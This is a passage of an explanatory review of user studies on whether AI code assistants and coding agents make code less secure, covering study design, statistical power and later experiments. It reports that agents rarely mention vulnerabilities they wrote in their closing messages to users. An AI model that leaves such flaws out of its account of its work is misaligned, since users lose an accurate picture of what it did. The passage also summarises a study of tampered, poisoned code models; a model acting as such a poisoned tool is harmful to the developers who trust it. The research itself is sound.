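Unlike the other explanations, the difference in scoring can be tested without new participants. Both teams released their participants' code, so other researchers could grade the C functions the way Perry et al. graded answers, and count the bugs in the Stanford answers the way "Lost at C" did. If the results still differed, the scoring would not be the reason.

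## What can user studies show about AI-written code today?

A randomised user study can show whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant than without one, which a test of the model alone can't show. But the experiments so far are too small to detect moderate effects, and they tested much weaker tools than the agents programmers now use. Their findings about how people handle AI-written code are more relevant today than the bug rates they measured.

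### A baseline and a filter

A later experiment shows why the control group matters. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write Java code with and without GitHub Copilot. The tasks used security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as setting up an encrypted connection. Every program the researchers analysed had at least one security mistake, whether or not it was written with Copilot. Without the control group, the mistakes in the Copilot programs might have been blamed on Copilot.

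In a user study, people can also reject or repair what the model writes. "Lost at C" shows little sign that this helped much. Summing the rows of the table by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues gives 99 severe bugs in 55 compiling functions for the five audited solutions that Codex wrote alone, or 1.80 per function, compared with 1.96 in the assisted group and 1.81 in the control group. Five solutions are too few for a firm comparison, and assisted participants typed most of their code themselves, so this is only a rough test of how well they filtered suggestions.

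### Students in place of professionals

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite two earlier studies in response to the objection that students may make mistakes that professionals avoid. Salman and colleagues (2015) found that students and professionals performed similarly on various measures of code quality, and Acar and colleagues (2017) found no difference between students and experienced developers in security-aware coding.

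The second study, in which Acar's team tested 307 GitHub users, is weaker support than it seems. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, the security of those users' code differed by years of experience. In the same paper's experiment with Google's Gemini, one standard deviation more programming experience (about five years) raised the odds of passing a security check by 23% according to its regression table, or 43% according to its text. Inexperience probably matters, even if being a student may matter little in itself.

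Beginners' higher bug rates don't bias the comparison in "Lost at C", since both groups were students. But the results might not apply to experts if an assistant affects them differently. In the Gemini experiment, developers without security experience scored 1.80 out of 5 on average without AI and 2.68 with the paid version. Those with security experience scored 1.81 and 2.00. If that pattern is real, a study of students makes assistants look better than they are for people with security training. However, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.15, calculated here from the published means and variances).

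### Low stakes and a warning about security

Participants in "Lost at C" had little at stake, since they were paid whether or not they finished and the shopping list programs they wrote would never face a real attack. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues concede that the awkward task may have frustrated some participants and led them to submit poor code, and that other tasks or languages might give different results. But they point out that participants used their own computers and worked on one connected project instead of a series of puzzles, much as in ordinary work. A laboratory would have given the researchers more control but made participants behave less naturally.

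The researchers also compare their participants' 0.15 bugs per line with a published figure of 0.07, and call the difference reasonable given the time constraints. This is weak evidence that the study was realistic, because the 0.07 comes from a 2015 company blog post and the audit in "Lost at C" counted every missing NULL check in a task designed to make such bugs likely.

Participants knew the researchers might measure security. If this made them check the AI assistant's suggestions more carefully than they would at work, the study would understate the harm to security.

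Mousavi and colleagues warned all 44 participants that security would be evaluated, yet only seven mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and five of those seven had copied the wording from the task description. Another participant asked Copilot for a security review, received advice about storing credentials safely, and finished without fixing the flaws.

The Gemini researchers instead used a cover story to hide the purpose of their experiment, though they still asked everyone to pay attention to security. They added the cover story after a pilot participant learned they wouldn't have AI and quit. Similar dropouts may also have affected "Lost at C".

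### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 50% of unassisted programmers write a secure answer to some task, and that an assistant lowers this to 36%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.64) / (0.50 − 0.36)² ≈ 190

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large, from 50% to 43%, takes about 790 people per group.

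A study with 29 people per group, like "Lost at C", would have about a 19% chance of detecting the fall to 36%. The rate would have to fall to about 17% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures don't apply directly to the main measure in "Lost at C", bugs per line, because it gives more information about each person than a single secure-or-insecure grade.

They do apply to the Stanford study's grades, where groups of 33 and 14 give about a 14% chance of detecting the true difference in this example. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With these group sizes, an observed difference must be at least about 31 percentage points to be significant, which is more than twice the true difference.

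Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues call for larger and more diverse studies, but recruiting developers is slow. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, the freelance platform Upwork invited 2,138 people, and 159 were in the final sample. The researchers chose that sample size to get 80% power to detect a medium-sized effect across three groups. Only 138 participants submitted working programs, so the security analysis had less power than planned.

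### What later user studies found

Four later experiments are relevant to the disagreement. The smallest, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, found no harm. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh and colleagues instead studied what developers accept from a model that someone has tampered with.

| Study | Participants | Task | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* | 25 students and professionals | Sign-in and transactions in C | Copilot |
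| *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* | 30 professionals | Security-related programming | Tampered completion and generation tools |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Website with user accounts, in Python | Free or paid Gemini |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Encrypted connection and Google login, in Java | Copilot with GPT-4o |

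The Gemini experiment is the most informative of these. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* reports average security scores of 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.077). With the free version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of passing a security check runs from 12% lower to 93% higher than without AI. With the paid version, it runs from 6% to 125% higher, before correction for multiple comparisons.

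The largest gain was in password storage. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% with free Gemini and 20% with paid Gemini. An exact test done for this report, with the two Gemini groups combined, gives a p-value a little under 0.01, just low enough to remain significant after correcting for the five types of flaw. SQL injection was also rarer with Gemini, at 7% with the free version and 14% with the paid version, compared with 21% without AI.

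These results count against Sandoval's suggestion that the answer "could flip" for web software, at least with newer models. However, the analysis excludes 51 of the 189 participants because they used the wrong tools or their programs didn't work. The researchers excluded them after assigning the groups, as also happened in "Lost at C".

Mousavi and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with "Lost at C". Copilot helped many more people get the harder program working (20 of 22, compared with 10 of 22 without it), but it made almost no difference to security. On the encrypted connection, 18 of 22 people with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed an outdated protocol, and nobody in either condition checked that the server's name matched its certificate. Almost everyone made these mistakes without Copilot, so it had little room to make security worse, and the results are weak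 evidence that it is safe.

The same study's results on confidence point slightly in the same direction as those of Perry et al. Participants recognised that their code was insecure in three of 44 cases with Copilot and eight of 44 without it, but the researchers found no significant effect.

The poisoning study supports Perry et al.'s account of how harm happens. Developers with a tampered tool were more likely to write insecure code, according to the summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* describes one developer who accepted a bad suggestion after running into an error message. Others avoided the insecure code because they ignored the tool and copied code from the web, or because they knew enough about vulnerabilities to check. Because the study used a tampered model, it doesn't measure how often an ordinary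 one does harm.

None of the three experiments with ordinary assistants found the overall harm that Perry et al. reported, so their results are closer to those of "Lost at C". Reviews haven't settled which result is right. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, call the evidence fragmented, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the two original studies as partly conflicting.

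In a 2024 review of 19 studies, Negri-Ribalta and colleagues found broad agreement that AI models "do not produce safe code", as quoted in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). That can be true even if people write equally unsafe code without AI.

### From short completions to whole changes

Codex suggestions in "Lost at C" stopped after 64 tokens, a few lines at most. A coding agent instead receives a task description, searches the project, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google statement from April 2026 that agents generate 75% of the company's new code, and a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, of whom 68% used agents daily at work.

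*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers, watched them code with AI, and concluded that security thinking moves from writing code to reviewing it. A study of small completions, where the programmer is still the main author, therefore tests only part of the security work.

The control group has changed too. Only one of the 159 developers in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* said they normally used no AI tool, and the researchers excluded seven others from the no-AI group for using one anyway. People in a no-AI group now work without their usual tools, so they may do worse than programmers who never relied on AI, which would make the assistant look better.

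### How secure is agents' code?

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested agents on 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it from a description that didn't mention security. They then ran separate tests for whether the code worked and whether it had the original vulnerability. With the best agent, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% both worked and were secure, so about four in five working solutions were vulnerable.

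Newer models do better. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports a September test by the security company Endor Labs on the same collection of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 37.4%, up from 19.6% for Fable 5.0. About 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions were therefore still vulnerable. Endor Labs asks agents to follow security best practices, drops some tasks with overly strict tests and gives no credit for memorised solutions, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones.

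Neither result measures how often bugs occur in ordinary work, because every task was one that a programmer had already got wrong. The original programmers would therefore score zero on this test. Scoring above zero doesn't make the agents safer than people, since another programmer might have avoided the mistake.

An earlier study of Copilot used a similar selection but reached a much more reassuring conclusion. According to Mousavi and colleagues, Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the starting points from which people had written vulnerable code. Copilot reproduced the same vulnerability about 33% of the time, which suggested that it was no worse than developers. Zhao and colleagues, however, consider their own results seriously concerning. Researchers would need new people to attempt the same tasks to know which reading is right. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes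 that benchmark studies typically lack such a matched human baseline.

There are easier ways to compare AI-written code with human-written code, but each has a drawback. *Not All Agents Are Equal* compares changes made by agents and by people in the same projects. The changes come from real work, but people may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep, which could explain a difference in quality. Egli and Balebako propose giving people and models identical exercises and running the code in identical environments. Their method analyses security only in code that passes functional tests, so it can have the same selection problem as "Lost at C". It also relies on an automatic rule checker and on indirect signs such as code complexity.

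For C, the closest recent evidence is an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They took 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects and made two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere handled memory safely. Five AI agents then wrote the missing code. On average, the agents' rate of avoiding the known vulnerability was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 91% when the similar code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. With a general reminder to follow good security practice, those rates were 100% and 68%. Each test checks for one known flaw, so code that passes may still have other bugs.

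### Which findings carry over

AI code assistants still tend to copy flaws from nearby code. Codex often repeated participants' own mistakes in its suggestions, and the 2026 agents also repeat unsafe patterns they find in a project.

People using today's tools may also leave bugs in the suggestions they accept. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues found that, in the assisted group's code, suggestions kept unchanged accounted for 16% of the lines and 16% of the bugs, while edited suggestions accounted for 18% of the lines and 20% of the bugs. Editing therefore didn't leave the code noticeably safer. The researchers give changed variable names as an example of these edits. A reviewer who gets a whole change from an agent has far more code to check, though a professional reviewer may be more thorough than a student finishing an assignment.

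Agents could make this easier, but they seldom warn users without being asked. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. The study's five agents had mentioned it in between 0% and 12% of cases in their original closing messages to the user. Asking for a review also helped in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, where Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated protocol settings but missed several flaws in the Google login task. Users benefit only if they ask for a review, and few of the participants did.

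The bug rates in "Lost at C" come from code-cushman-001 on an unusual task, so they don't carry over to today's tools. Even if one accepts the statistics behind the 10% limit on the increase in bugs, that limit doesn't carry over either, because it depends on how much of the code the AI wrote. Codex's suggestions supplied 34% of the assisted group's lines. If AI-written lines had 30% more bugs than human ones, and people's own code stayed the same, the total would rise by about 10% (0.34 × 30%). If AI wrote 75% of the code, the share Google has reported, the same difference in bug rates would raise the total by about 23%. If a newer model instead writes 30% fewer bugs per line than people do, a larger share of AI code means a larger improvement.
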